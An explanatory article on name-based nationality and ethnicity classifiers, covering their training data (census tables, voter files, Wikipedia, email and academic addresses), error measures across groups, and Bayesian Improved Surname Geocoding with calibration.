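# Name-based nationality and ethnicity classifiers: training data, accuracy across groups, and uses

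## What a name can and cannot say about origin

A name-based classifier takes a personal name and returns a nationality, ethnic, racial or religious category, or a probability for each. The simplest kind looks the name up in a table. Of the some 696,000 people named Lee in the 2020 US Census, 43.9% identified as Asian or Pacific Islander, 33.2% as White, 15.3% as Black, 4.2% as two or more races, 2.5% as Hispanic and 0.9% as American Indian or Alaska Native, according to HowManyOfMe's *How Common Is the Last Name Lee?* A classifier with no other information about a particular Lee can do little better than return these percentages as probabilities. Other surnames predict race or ethnicity much more reliably. In the same census, 91% of people named Garcia identified as Hispanic, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States* (2026). The Bureau's *Hispanic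 Surnames Rise in Popularity* (2017) reports that in 2010 over 98% of people named Xiong were Asian and almost 98% of people named Yoder were White.

A classifier learns its associations from reference data, which are names whose categories are known. Users then apply it to a target population, which seldom matches the reference data. For instance, Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) point out in *ℓBISG* that most Florida voters named Lee are White or Black. National figures for Lee would therefore mislead anyone who used them in Florida.

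People use these classifiers when they have a long list of names but no record of the category they want to study. Chasalow and colleagues mention research on health disparities and racial gaps in voter turnout, and the enforcement of fair-lending law. *What's in a Name?*, an essay by sociologists who surveyed 19,924 scholars about their own identities, adds diversity programmes, corporate marketing and political campaigns. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises consumer lenders, had its own version by 2014. It describes this version as a proxy, an inferred category that stands in for one nobody recorded (CFPB 2014).

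The category is often missing because of the law. Dasanaike (2026) writes in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* that France prohibits the collection of racial and ethnic data and Turkey avoids it as politically sensitive. *Testing racial predictions with BISG* (Online College Math Teacher, 2026) starts from the fact that American regulators expect banks and insurers not to discriminate by race, yet the firms generally may not ask customers their race. Mortgages are the main exception, and the CFPB used mortgage applicants who had reported their race to check its proxy. In other records, such as newspaper bylines and lists of campaign donors, the category is missing because nobody had a reason to record more than the names.

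### How names come to signal origin

Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, argue that names become associated with ethnic groups through many separate decisions by parents, who often choose names that mark a child's religion, ethnicity or class, and sometimes choose names that hide them. The association is not inherent in the name. A classifier learns the resulting consensus about a name in a particular population, not a fact about the person who has it.

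The clearest clue to origin in a name is its language. Surnames that end in "dez" are often Hispanic, and names that start with "Zh" are more likely to be Chinese. How useful a few surnames are for identifying a group also depends on how many of its members share them. The ten most common surnames among Hispanic Americans cover 14.2% of that population, while the top ten among people who identified as White alone cover 4.4%. Joshua Comenetz, who manages the Census Bureau's names project, is not surprised by the Hispanic figure because the most common Hispanic surnames come from one language.

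Names can also indicate religion and caste, though unevenly. Dasanaike gave a Google language model, Gemini 3 Flash, the names of Lebanese voters whose religious sect is recorded in the electoral roll. The model correctly identified the sect of 97.4% of Armenian Orthodox voters but only 12.2% of Roman Catholics, whose names may overlap too much with those of other Christians. In land records from the Indian state of Bihar, it identified 97.3% of people from the Scheduled Castes, the official term for historically disadvantaged Dalit communities, because surnames such as Paswan and Dusadh are well-known caste names there. Using the same categories, the model identified only 48.0% of Scheduled Caste members among elected village heads in Rajasthan, where names lack consistent caste markers. Each caste percentage is based on only 75 people, but chance is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

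Immigrants bring distinctive names into a country, and these can indicate where a family came from for a generation or more. Among the 1,000 most common surnames in the United States, all but one of those that grew fastest between 2010 and 2020 were predominantly Asian. The exception was Ali, which Comenetz describes as common in South Asia, East Africa and the Middle East. The name is a good clue to a Muslim family background but does not reliably indicate race. In the 2020 figures given by HowManyOfMe's *How Common Is the Last Name Ali?*, 41.8% of Americans with the name are Asian or Pacific Islander, 31.5% Black and 18.8% White.

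### How the signal gets lost

Lockhart and colleagues trace the heavy overlap between Black and White names in the United States to the history of slavery. Johnson is a typical example, since a person with that surname has a 54% probability of being White and a 34% probability of being Black. A few surnames are exceptions, such as Washington, which belonged to a group that was more than 87% Black in 2010. Colonial rule had a similar effect elsewhere. In 1849 the Spanish governor of the Philippines ordered families to adopt surnames from an official catalogue, much of it Spanish. As a result, a classifier built on American surname data will classify a Filipino named Garcia as Hispanic.

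Families also pass names across ethnic lines. A classifier that reads only surnames gives a woman who took her husband's surname the same result as her husband, and a child adopted from Korea by a family named Miller the same result as any other Miller. Lockhart and colleagues' survey of scholars provides some evidence on marriage. Among those whose race the software got wrong, 15% of the women had published under different last names, compared with 7% of the men.

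Other people change their names by choice or under pressure. The Migration Policy Institute's *New Country, New Name?* (2026) describes migrants who switch between Juan, Jean and John, drop accents that official forms do not recognise, or use one name at home and another in public. One reason to do so is that research has linked locally familiar names to higher incomes and better chances of a job interview. Some migrants arrive without a surname. Many Afghans and Indonesians have a single name, and Ethiopians and Somalis traditionally use the names of their father and grandfather, so they have to supply a surname that is not part of their custom when a form requires a "last name". Governments have also forced minorities to take majority names.

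Converting names to the Latin alphabet also removes distinctions between them. Lockhart and colleagues give the example of two Mandarin names, 张伟 (masculine) and 张薇 (feminine), which both become "Zhang, Wei". Conversion can hide origin in the same way, which accounts for much of the difficulty of classifying the surname Lee. Three surnames that are distinct in their original scripts can all be written Lee: an English one from an Old English word for a meadow or clearing, the Chinese 李, which other families write as Li, Lei or Ly, and the Korean 이.

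### Citizenship, ancestry, race and perception

Even if names were perfectly informative, a classifier's designers would still have to decide what it should predict. In law, nationality is citizenship, the tie between a person and a state, and it need not match the country where the person lives. Ethnicity is membership of a group that shares some mixture of descent, language, religion and custom, while ancestry refers only to descent. Race is a coarser scheme that institutions and people use to classify others, and US statistics record it by asking people to choose from a fixed set of categories. Those categories fit other countries poorly. Lockhart and colleagues note, for example, that "African American" cannot represent the ways people classify one another in Africa. Perceived origin is whatever a stranger concludes from reading the name.

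Grace Lee, an invented example, holds a Jamaican passport and lives in Toronto. Her father's grandfather came to Jamaica from southern China, and her other ancestors came from West Africa. She ticks "Black" on forms, and she converted to Islam as an adult. A recruiter who sees her name on an application assumes that she is Korean. A classifier that returns "Korean" is wrong about her citizenship, residence, ancestry, self-reported race and religion. It is right about her perceived origin, which may be what matters in a study of how recruiters treat applicants.

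A tool's label is a poor guide to which of these it estimates. *The Legibility Gap* (2026) describes two widely available services. Nationalize.io takes a surname and returns a ranked list of countries with probabilities that add up to one. Ethnea takes a full name and assigns an ethnicity, such as English, Chinese, Hispanic or Arab, based in large part on where people with that name work. It finds everyone with the name in a large database of scientific publications and uses the addresses of their institutions. It returns "UNKNOWN" when no category dominates or the data are too thin.

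Perceived origin has to be measured separately from actual origin. *An Email Experiment to Identify the Effect of Racial Discrimination* (2019) used names that signalled race to different degrees to test for racial discrimination by lawyers. Actual frequencies came from the Florida voter file, where 998 White voters and 454 Black voters had the first name Terence. A Terence in that file is therefore about 69% likely to be White if those are the only two options. The researchers then asked online workers to guess whether the bearer of each name was White or Black, and used the share of guesses as the name's perceived race. Lockhart and colleagues would restrict name-based inference to questions about how others classify a person, and consider it unsuitable for studies of self-identity or legal status. Much of its actual use is for purposes they consider unsuitable, since regulators and health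 researchers usually want to know how people would describe themselves. For them the name is only a proxy, and its usefulness depends on how often it is wrong and for which groups.

### Counting the errors

Four terms describe how well a classifier performs, and an invented example can define them. Suppose a classifier gives each of 1,000 voters a probability of being Black, and 250 of the voters are actually Black.

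| Probability of being Black | Voters | Black voters among them | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 90 | Black |
| 70% | 100 | 70 | Black |
| 20% | 300 | 60 | Not Black |
| 6% | 500 | 30 | Not Black |
| All voters | 1,000 | 250 | 200 labelled Black |

Hard classification assigns each person to one category, usually the most probable, and discards the probabilities. Here it labels 200 voters Black, of whom 160 are Black. Recall is the share of a group's members whom the classifier puts in that group, which here is 160 of the 250 Black voters, or 64%. Precision is the share of the people it puts in the group who belong there, which is 160 of 200, or 80%.

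A classifier is calibrated if, among people given a 70% probability of belonging to a group, about 70% do belong, and likewise for other probabilities. This holds in every row of the table, so adding up the probabilities gives the right total (90 + 70 + 60 + 30 = 250). Counting the hard labels gives 200, a fifth too few. The labels miss the 90 Black voters in the bottom two rows, where each voter is probably not Black. Chasalow and colleagues found this kind of error in real data on Florida voters. Assigning every voter to the most likely race overstated the White share of the electorate by 5.8 percentage points, while averaging the probabilities understated it by 1.4.

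A classifier can be perfectly calibrated and still be of little use. If 250 of 1,000 voters were Black, a classifier that gave every voter a 25% probability of being Black would be perfectly calibrated, but it could not tell which voters were Black.

Precision also depends on the share of each group in the population, even if the classifier's error rates for each group stay the same. In the table, the classifier correctly labels 64% of Black voters and wrongly labels 40 of the 750 others (about 5%) as Black, which gives a precision of 80%. In a town with 50 Black voters out of 1,000, the same rates would produce about 32 correct labels and 51 wrong ones, and precision would drop to 39%.

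Overall accuracy, the figure developers prefer to quote, can hide all of this. The invented classifier classifies 870 of the 1,000 voters correctly, but a rule that labelled nobody Black would be right for 750. Online College Math Teacher shows the same problem with real voters in one Florida county, where a standard method was right 88% of the time. Nearly four in five of those voters were White, so labelling everyone White would have been right nearly 80% of the time. A measure that averages the success rate for a group's members with the rate for everyone else was 0.90 for Hispanic voters, 0.72 for Black voters and 0.50, no better than chance, for the residual "Other" category.

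Some errors cannot be fixed using the surname alone. A hard classifier based on the national figures labels everyone named Lee Asian or Pacific Islander, because that is the largest group with the surname, at 43.9%, and is then wrong about 56% of them. A larger surname table or a better algorithm would not help if the surname were still the only input. Only more information about the person, such as a first name or an address, could reduce this error.

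### Four families of method

The methods differ mainly in where they get that information. Name lists treat a person as a member of a group if the surname is on the group's list, as with the lists for six Asian American groups that *asian american ethnic id by surname* derived from millions of Social Security records. Methods that add an address, above all Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combine the racial make-up of a surname with that of a neighbourhood. For someone named Johnson, living in Essex County, New Jersey, raises the probability of being Black from 34% to 74%. Models of spelling learn which letter sequences go with which groups, so they can handle names that are not in any table; *Predicting Race and Ethnicity From the Sequence of Characters in a Name* (2018) does this for American racial categories and *NameBERT* (2026) for 99 countries. Large language models, the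 newest family, sort a name into one of the categories given in a prompt, using associations from their training text. The other three families all start from names already labelled with their bearers' groups.

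## Where the labelled names come from

Developers usually take labelled names from records that other people made for other purposes. The label may be the person's own answer on a form, the category a Wikipedia editor gave the person's article, or the country in an address. A classifier learns to reproduce that label, even if its developer calls the output something else.

### Census tables

The decennial US census, which is meant to cover the entire population, is the broadest source of American labels. People choose their own racial category unless another member of the household fills in the form. The Census Bureau's *Last Name Data From the 2020 Census* (2026) traces the Bureau's surname tables back to a 1909 report on the white population of 1790. The modern series began in 1990 with figures from a follow-up survey, and the Bureau has used the census itself since 2000.

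The 2020 edition appeared in April 2026. The Census Bureau's *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026) lists 156,621 last names and 53,615 first names, each with at least 100 bearers. *Frequently Occurring Surnames from the 2010 Census* had 162,253 surnames. The surname list shrank while the population grew, possibly because the Bureau revised its methods between the two editions. The addition of first names is the more important change, since the Bureau's *First Name Data From the 2020 Census* (2026) mentions only one earlier release of them, for 1990. First names help most in classifying Black Americans, whose first names are often more distinctive than their surnames.

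The 100-person threshold removes about a tenth of the people and nearly all of the names. Li (2023), in *Can We Trust Race Prediction?*, reports that the 2010 table covers 90% of the population and that about 3.9 million surnames occurred only once in that census. By 2020 there were 7.8 million distinct last names, according to The Journal's *Asian surnames have been the fastest growing in the U.S*, and the new table contains about 2% of them. Some groups are more likely to be missing than others. Li gives Jurczewsky, Semuyaba and Ng'ethe as examples of absent names, and warns that researchers who drop unmatched people from a study may exclude Africans and Eastern Europeans without noticing.

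All the tables are national. The Census Bureau's *Most Common First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026) notes that they contain no combinations of first and last names, so they give the racial make-up of everyone named Michael and of everyone named Lee, but not of everyone named Michael Lee. A classifier that uses both the first-name and last-name tables must therefore assume something about how the two names combine.

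Confidentiality rules also affect the figures. The Census Bureau withheld some racial percentages from its *Decennial Census Surname Files (2010, 2000)*. For 2020, its safeguards alter the counts themselves, making some negative. The standard files omit the negative counts, while a separate set of research files keeps them. Adding up a small group across many names without them can therefore give too high a total. For example, if two surnames have no Native American bearers and their altered counts are 3 and −3, the research files give the correct total of zero, but the standard files give 3.

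The percentages give the share of people with a name who belong to a group, and are easy to misread as the share of the group with that name. The Journal presents Pierre, Washington, Jefferson, Mohamed and Booker as the most common last names among African Americans, but they are probably the names whose bearers are most likely to be Black. Almost 2 million Americans were named Johnson in 2010, and about a third of people with that name are Black, so Johnson must be far more common among Black Americans than Pierre.

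### Voter files and loan records

Voter files, unlike the census tables, can give each person's full name and race. A few southern states ask people for their race when they register to vote, and many researchers have used only Florida's file. *Predicting Race and Ethnicity From the Sequence of Characters in a Name* used Florida's 2017 file, with about 13 million voters, to build the software package ethnicolr. Two thirds of those voters were White and 2% were Asian. The developers removed multiracial and Native American voters because there were so few of them, so the classifier assigns every Native American to another group. The file also omits people who never registered, and the paper warns that Black and Hispanic people are especially likely to be unregistered. It also warns that Floridians may name their children differently from people in other states.

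Li bought 2023 voter data for all 50 states from L2, a commercial vendor, to cover voters outside the South. This produced about 158 million labelled voters. Where self-reported race was unavailable, Li converted the vendor's "ethnicity" field into racial categories, so that German, Irish and English became White, and Chinese, Indian and Japanese became Asian. At least 84% of the labels come from this field rather than from self-reported race, and among Hispanic voters the figure is 98%.

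Li describes these as ethnicities that people report. But American voter registration forms do not ask whether someone is German or Irish, so L2 must have got this information elsewhere, most likely by inferring much of it from the names. If so, a model trained on these data is partly learning to copy another name-based classifier. The data also include few Black voters. Only 4% of the labelled voters are Black, compared with 12.6% of the US population, because the Black label depends almost entirely on self-reports from the states that collect them. A Black voter named Johnson in a state that does not ask about race could easily have an English "ethnicity" in the file, and Li's conversion would then label that voter White.

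Before the 2020 census tables came out, the standard list of first names came from mortgage applications. Li counts about 2.66 million observations and 91,526 different first names in it, but it leaves out everyone who never applied for a mortgage. Li tested the list on small-business borrowers by adding it to a method that already used surnames and addresses. This made coverage of Black borrowers 43.4% worse, because the method could not classify people whose first names were not on the list. Li's replacement, with 51 million observations from the voter data, improved coverage by up to 46.6% but introduced the vendor's labels. The new census table avoids both the missing names and the vendor's labels for any first name with at least 100 bearers.

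The small-business borrowers came from the Paycheck Protection Program, a federal loan scheme during the Covid-19 pandemic. Self-reported race makes their records valuable for testing, but only about 1.2 million of 11.5 million loans had both a reported race and a personal name. Black borrowers were the largest group, at 46%, partly because the government gave priority to minority-owned businesses in the scheme's last months. Li therefore drew a sample of 200,000 borrowers that matched the country's racial make-up.

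Jens Kandt and Paul Longley of University College London built the British classifier Ethnicity Estimator from the 2011 census of England and Wales, in which people chose their own ethnic group from a list that includes Indian, Pakistani and Black Caribbean. Individual census records are confidential, so the researchers worked with them under secure access, and other developers cannot simply download the names.

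### Wikipedia

Developers who want to predict nationality have often used Wikipedia, because it covers more of the world than any census and is free to copy. Its volunteer editors supply the labels by sorting biographies into categories such as "German people".

Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2014) collected the names for the classifier EthnicSeer from Wikipedia, as they describe in *Science and Ethnicity*. Their program started from the category for each of 19 nationalities and followed the subcategories down four levels, keeping those with titles that suggested lists of people. Some of the entries it collected were not personal names, such as the Spice Girls, a band listed under "British musicians". It also labelled the names under "British people of Indian descent" as English. The researchers removed obvious mistakes by hand as best they could, which left 215,672 names. The groups range in size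 from 859 Vietnamese names to 35,101 German names.

Wu and colleagues merged the 19 nationalities into 12 ethnic groups. They put Iranian names with Egyptian, Iraqi, Lebanese, Syrian and Tunisian names in a group called Arabic, although they knew that Iranian names are different. They labelled Colombian and Venezuelan names Spanish. There is no group for sub-Saharan Africa, Turkey or Indonesia, although they consider the 12 groups representative of the world's larger ethnicities. EthnicSeer therefore gives a Nigerian author one of the 12 labels, and Wu and colleagues recorded the author as "other" only if the classifier's confidence in the best label was a third or less.

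Ethnicolr includes a second set of models trained on an older Wikipedia collection of about 134,000 usable names in 13 categories. Almost a third of the names are British, while fewer than 3% are in the category for Africans. The categories combine geography with religion. "Muslim" is a branch of "GreaterAfrican" and "Jewish" is a branch of "GreaterEuropean", so a Pakistani Muslim could belong under either "Muslim" or "Indian SubContinent". Each name appears only once, however many people have it, so the collection does not show which names are common.

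Name2Nat, a Python package, uses a much larger Wikipedia collection, with about 1.1 million names from 173 countries, but it has almost no names from some of them. *NameBERT* points out that Laos has 26 names for training and another seven for checking the model. All of these collections depend on who gets a Wikipedia article. Name2Nat's names come from the English edition, which is likely to include Laotian politicians or athletes but few other people from Laos.

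### Email, Twitter and academic addresses

NamePrism, a free classifier for academic research, is based on far more names than any of the Wikipedia tools. According to its website, it uses 74 million labelled names from 118 countries, which the developers assigned to 39 nationality groups. About 68 million came from email data and 6 million from Twitter. The developers also used the contact lists of 57 million email users to learn which names often occur together, since people mostly write to others like themselves.

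Outsiders cannot check these data. Ye (2019), in *The Secret Lives of Names?*, says that the email-based material is corporate property and the company does not allow anyone to share it. Ye therefore built a public substitute for the contact lists from 286 million tweets and the connections of 922,140 Twitter users, choosing users with between 50 and 500 followers to avoid celebrities and automated accounts. Researchers can use the substitute to study which names occur together, but the 74 million labelled names remain unavailable, and Ye still needed them to test how well the substitute predicted nationality.

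Those 74 million labels record the country where each person lives. A Pakistani engineer in London is therefore labelled British, and so is her London-born daughter, for whom the label may well be right. NamePrism's output is called nationality, but the data don't record anyone's citizenship or ancestry.

NameBERT's labels have the same weakness. Its developers used the Open Academic Graph, a database of more than 130 million publications and 35 million authors, and took each author's country from the end of their institutional address. They labelled an author at "University of Oxford, UK" as British, for example. They discarded authors who listed addresses in different countries, which left 1.34 million names from 99 countries. This removed some migrants, but a Chinese chemist who has only published from Oxford would still be labelled British.

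For large countries, such errors may not matter much. The name "Y. Wang" appears in 14 countries in the data, but 56.5% of its bearers have Chinese addresses, so the model still predicts "China". Small countries with many emigrants are more vulnerable. Bhutan has fewer than 50 verified names in the data. If, hypothetically, ten researchers with a particular Bhutanese surname worked in Bhutan and 30 in Australia, the classifier would learn to label the surname Australian.

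NameBERT's developers used a language model, GPT-4o, to check whether a sample of names fitted their countries. It accepted 84% overall, about 95% for East Asian countries and about 60% for African ones. The African figure could mean that many of the labels are wrong, or that GPT-4o is worse at judging African names. GPT-4o also applied a stricter test to countries with distinctive naming customs, where a name had to be characteristic of the country, than to multicultural countries, where it only had to be plausible. An emigrant's name could easily pass the plausibility test, so the 84% is not an estimate of how many labels match the person's nationality.

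Among academic authors at American institutions, 12.4% of entries give only an initial instead of a first name. Names from younger generations are also scarce, presumably because it takes years to start publishing. Compared with Social Security records of births from 1954 to 1999, Paul is about as common among these authors as expected, while Brittany appears only 12% as often as expected. For 57 countries with too few real names, the developers added names generated by a language model.

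### What the categories hide

The same person can receive very different labels from these sources. Reza Ahmadi, a fictional chemist, grew up in Iran, now works in Munich and has a Wikipedia article that describes him as Iranian. His likely labels are as follows.

| Reference data | Categories | Label for Reza Ahmadi |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia names for EthnicSeer | 12 ethnic groups | Arabic |
| Wikipedia names for ethnicolr | 13 groups | Probably "GreaterAfrican, Muslim" |
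| Wikipedia names for Name2Nat | 173 countries | Iran |
| Email and Twitter names for NamePrism | 39 nationality groups | German |
| Academic addresses for *NameBERT* | 99 countries | Germany |
| US census, if he moved to Chicago | 6 groups | White, if he followed the official definition |

These are the training labels, and a classifier could still recognise his name as Iranian if enough people with similar names lived in Iran. EthnicSeer and the models trained on American census tables have no Iranian category, so they could not classify it as Iranian.

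The six American groups leave out the most detail. The Census Bureau (2023) published separate population counts for 104 groups within the White category, including Dutch and Lebanese, and for 62 within the Black category, including Congolese and Grenadian. It also counted 1,187 American Indian and Alaska Native tribes and villages. The census name tables merge all of these into the broad groups, and many voter-file models use only four groups. In those models, Hispanic is an alternative to White and Black, so a Dominican who identifies as both Black and Hispanic counts as Hispanic only.

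NamePrism sorts 118 countries into 39 groups, an average of about three per group. This gives the classifier more names per group to learn from, but users cannot separate the countries within a group.

Borders often cut across naming traditions, so country labels can be less precise than they look. Someone named Andrey Ivanov may be Russian or Ukrainian, and no classifier can tell which from the name. Country labels also hide differences within a country, such as those between Sikh and Tamil names in India. *NameBERT* reports that the language model GPT-5 chose the right country out of 99 for 58.6% of test names. On the same names, it was right 75.3% of the time when the researchers merged the countries into 39 groups, and 79.1% with 12 groups. Accuracy rose because mistaking a Ukrainian for a Russian, for example, stops counting as an error once both belong to the same group.

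A developer with enough names is safer starting with fine categories. Users who only need a result for Eastern Europe can add the probabilities for countries such as Russia and Ukraine, but they cannot split an "Eastern European" result into countries.

### The unsettled American categories

American classifiers also depend on official categories that the government can change. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets them for all federal agencies. In its revision, OMB (2024) calls them "sociopolitical constructs" and says they do not attempt to define race biologically or genetically.

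The revision replaced separate questions about race and Hispanic origin with a single question. It also added a Middle Eastern or North African category, which the Department of Education's summary lists alongside White, Black, Asian, Hispanic and the other main groups. According to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026), many Hispanic, Middle Eastern and North African people had been choosing "some other race" on federal surveys, which left researchers unable to identify them. The new category could eventually let name-based classifiers separate many Arab and Iranian names from European ones. The 2020 name tables lack this category, so the White share of people named Ali presumably includes many Arab Americans.

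Most of the change has yet to be put into practice. OMB (2025) postponed the compliance deadline for federal data collections from March to September 2029. OMB (2026) then gave the main agencies until March 2027 to submit their plans, the second extension of that deadline. In a notice dated 11 May 2026, the Census Bureau said it would use the old 1997 categories in the 2027 American Community Survey, its large annual sample survey. Talking Points Memo reports that as recently as April the Bureau had confirmed it would use the new ones.

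In September 2026 the Census Bureau proposed removing questions about race and ethnicity from the 2030 census. Its *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) argues that the count should be "colorblind" and calls race an immaterial personal characteristic. The public filed nearly 150,000 comments by the 2 November deadline, most of them opposed, according to The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026). The rule was still a proposal in mid-November.

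Even without a new rule, comparisons between editions of the name tables need care. The number of Americans counted as two or more races rose from 9 million in 2010 to 33.8 million in 2020. Contreras (2026), in *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline*, notes that the Bureau attributes a substantial share of the increase to better question design, coding and processing. A surname can therefore look more multiracial in the 2020 table than in the 2010 one even if the same people have it and identify as they did before.

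If the proposal takes effect, the 2020 name tables could be the last based on nearly everyone's own answers. The American Community Survey could still ask about race, but it samples too few people to measure the racial make-up of rare surnames. The Bureau could also take race from government records, as it already does in some other work. Contreras reports that the Bureau has not said whether such records would replace people's own answers in 2030. If they did, a classifier trained on the resulting tables would learn the race the government had on file for people with each name.

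## Combining a surname with an address

The census tables give the same racial percentages for everyone with a given surname, wherever they live. Li points out that, with perfect information, the best prediction of a person's race would be the most common race among people with the same surname in the same place. The Census Bureau doesn't publish data that detailed, but it does publish the racial make-up of each common surname nationwide and of each county, census tract and block. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) uses these two sources to estimate the racial make-up of people with a given surname in a given place.

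### The formula

In the notation below, P(group | surname) means the probability that someone belongs to a group given their surname, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

P(group | surname, place) ∝ P(group | place) × P(surname | group, place)

The method multiplies each group's share of the local population by how common the surname is among the group's members there. It then divides each result by the total for all groups, which gives probabilities that add up to one.

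The last term is the difficulty, since no public table shows what share of the Black residents of a particular tract are named Lee. BISG uses the surname's frequency in the whole group instead. This is correct only if surname and place are independent within each group, so that Black residents of the tract are as likely to be named Lee as Black people anywhere else. The attraction of the assumption is that it reduces the data the method needs, as *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) notes. A second use of Bayes' rule expresses the surname's frequency in terms of the percentages in the census table:

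P(surname | group) ∝ P(group | surname) / P(group)

Putting this into the first formula gives BISG:

P(group | surname, place) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(group | place) / P(group)

Dividing by the group's national share, P(group), avoids counting its size twice. For example, white people make up a large share of the people with most surnames and of the residents of most places because there are so many of them.

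The following invented example applies the formula to one surname in two census tracts. Other groups live in the country and in both tracts, but none of their members have this surname, so their probability is zero.

| | White | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people with the surname | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Share of the national population | 60% | 12% | 6% |
| Share of tract A | 30% | 60% | 3% |
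| Surname × tract A ÷ national | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| **Probability in tract A** | 14% | 71% | 14% |
| Share of tract B | 80% | 6% | 6% |
| Surname × tract B ÷ national | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| **Probability in tract B** | 52% | 10% | 39% |

When a Black person with this surname moves from tract A to tract B, their estimated probability of being Black falls from 71% to 10%. If the independence assumption holds, both figures are right on average, and about 10 of every 100 people with the surname in tract B are Black, but the formula does not identify which 10. A hard classifier labels all 100 as White, including the Black and Asian people among them. In tract A, it labels everyone with the surname as Black, including the White and Asian residents.

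BISG is therefore best at identifying Black people who live among other Black people, and tends to miss those in mostly White areas. The two groups probably differ in other ways, such as income, so the people it misses are not a random sample of Black people.

### Origins in health insurance

BISG came out of research on health insurance. Commercial health plans needed to know their members' race and ethnicity to address disparities in care, but often had no record of it. *A New Method for Estimating Race/Ethnicity and Associated Disparities* (Elliott, Fremont and colleagues, 2008) combined surnames with addresses using Bayes' rule. *Using the Census Bureau's Surname List to Improve Estimates of Race/Ethnicity* (Elliott, Morrison and colleagues, 2009) added the Census Bureau's latest surname table and tested the resulting method on 1,921,133 members of a national health plan.

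The new estimates correlated at 0.76 with the members' own answers. They were 19% more efficient than the earlier version's estimates, meaning roughly that the earlier version would have needed 19% more people to reach the same precision. They were also 41% more efficient than estimates from surnames alone and 108% more efficient than estimates from addresses alone. The estimates improved most for Black and Asian members, for whom the earlier version had been weakest. Native American and multiracial members remained hard to identify.

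### When surname and place are not independent

The independence assumption often fails because the American categories combine people with different naming traditions who settled in different places. Greengard and Gelman (2023), in *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation*, give the example of Fort Lee, New Jersey, where Korean surnames are common, while Asian surnames across the river in Manhattan are much more likely to be Chinese. Park is both a Korean and an English surname, so BISG will tend to understate the probability that someone named Park is Asian in Fort Lee, and overstate it in places where most Asian residents are Chinese. Imai, Olivella and Rosenman (2022), in *Addressing census data problems in race imputation*, note that Santos may be common among Hispanic people in one area and among Brazilian Americans in another. The census counts Brazilian Americans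 as non-Hispanic White.

To measure the error caused by the independence assumption, Greengard and Gelman calculated all three terms of the formula from the self-reported race in the 2020 Florida voter file, then tested BISG on the same voters. Since every term was exact for these voters, any error had to come from the assumption.

The statewide totals were within about 2% of the true totals for every group, but the county totals were much less accurate. BISG undercounted Hispanic voters in 88% of counties, and in nearly half of all counties it missed at least a quarter of them. It undercounted Asian and Pacific Islander voters in 90% of counties. Yet it overcounted Hispanic voters by about 36,000 statewide, so large overcounts in a few counties must have outweighed the undercounts elsewhere.

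Greengard and Gelman do not investigate the cause. One likely contributor is White people with Hispanic surnames. Suppose 90% of Florida voters with a certain surname are Hispanic and 10% are White, in a state where 16% of all voters are Hispanic and 65% are White. In a county that is 2% Hispanic and 85% White, BISG gives a voter with this surname only a 46% probability of being Hispanic, because it assumes that White people with the surname are spread across the state like other White people. But if most of them got the name from a Hispanic spouse or ancestor, they probably live near Hispanic families. Few would then live in this county, and the true probability would be closer to 90%.

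Adding an address to a surname still improves the predictions. For each combination of surname and county, Greengard and Gelman added up the gaps between the predicted and actual shares of the groups. The average total was 0.253 with the surname alone and 0.175 with BISG, a reduction of almost a third. With the county alone, it was 0.686.

### Calibrating to known totals

Greengard and Gelman correct the predictions by raking, which adjusts them to match totals from other sources. The procedure first adds up the BISG predictions for every registered voter in a state. Suppose they imply 300,000 Asian voters, but the Current Population Survey, a federal survey that asks about voter registration, estimates 240,000. The procedure multiplies every voter's probability of being Asian by 0.8 and adjusts the other groups in the same way. Each voter's probabilities may then no longer add up to one,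 so the procedure rescales them, which throws the state totals off slightly. It repeats the two steps until the totals match and each voter's probabilities add up to one.

In Florida in 2020, the repair reduced the mean absolute error from 10% to 4%, and in North Carolina from 7% to 3%. The test conditions were somewhat favourable to the repair, because Greengard and Gelman drew samples of voters whose racial make-up matched the survey, so the totals they imposed were exactly right for the people they tested. In practice the survey has errors, partly because some people do not respond.

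Mathematically, the repair is equivalent to multiplying BISG's probability for each group by a statewide multiplier specific to that group, then rescaling. It can therefore correct a general tendency to predict too many Asian voters, but not errors that arise because Korean surnames are common in one county and rare in the next.

For example, a post on Gelman's blog, *all the little decisions we have to make* (2025), compares the two methods for the surname Lee in two Washington State counties, using the team's software package, caliBISG.

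| Probability that someone named Lee is Asian or Pacific Islander | BISG | Calibrated BISG |
|---|---|---|
| Spokane County (about 2% Asian) | 27% | 11% |
| King County, which includes Seattle (almost 20% Asian) | 75% | 52% |

In both counties, calibration cuts the odds of being Asian rather than White by about two-thirds, as a single statewide multiplier would. One of the package's developers considers BISG's 75% too high because only about 45% of Lees nationwide are Asian. But King County's Asian share is about three times the national one, so the percentage of Lees there who are Asian should be well above 45%. BISG and the calibrated estimates probably differ partly because the calibrated figures describe registered voters, and many Asian residents are not citizens. Washington's voter file does not record race, so it cannot be used to determine which figure is closer to the truth. When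 the post appeared, calibrated estimates were available for seven states.

### Blocks where the census counted nobody

Smaller areas usually give more accurate predictions, because a person's block is a better guide to their ethnicity than their county is. But the census is also more likely to have counted no members of a group in a smaller area, and the formula then multiplies that group's probability by zero. A person named Gutiérrez who lives in a block with no recorded Hispanic residents gets a zero probability of being Hispanic, however distinctive the name.

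Imai and colleagues looked for such cases among 37.8 million voters in six southern states, about 91% of whom had reported their race. Almost a million lived in a block where the 2010 census had counted nobody of their group. Fewer than 1% of White voters lived in such a block, compared with 20% of Asian voters across the six states and 31% in South Carolina. Some had moved in after the census, and the census may have missed others or altered the counts to protect privacy.

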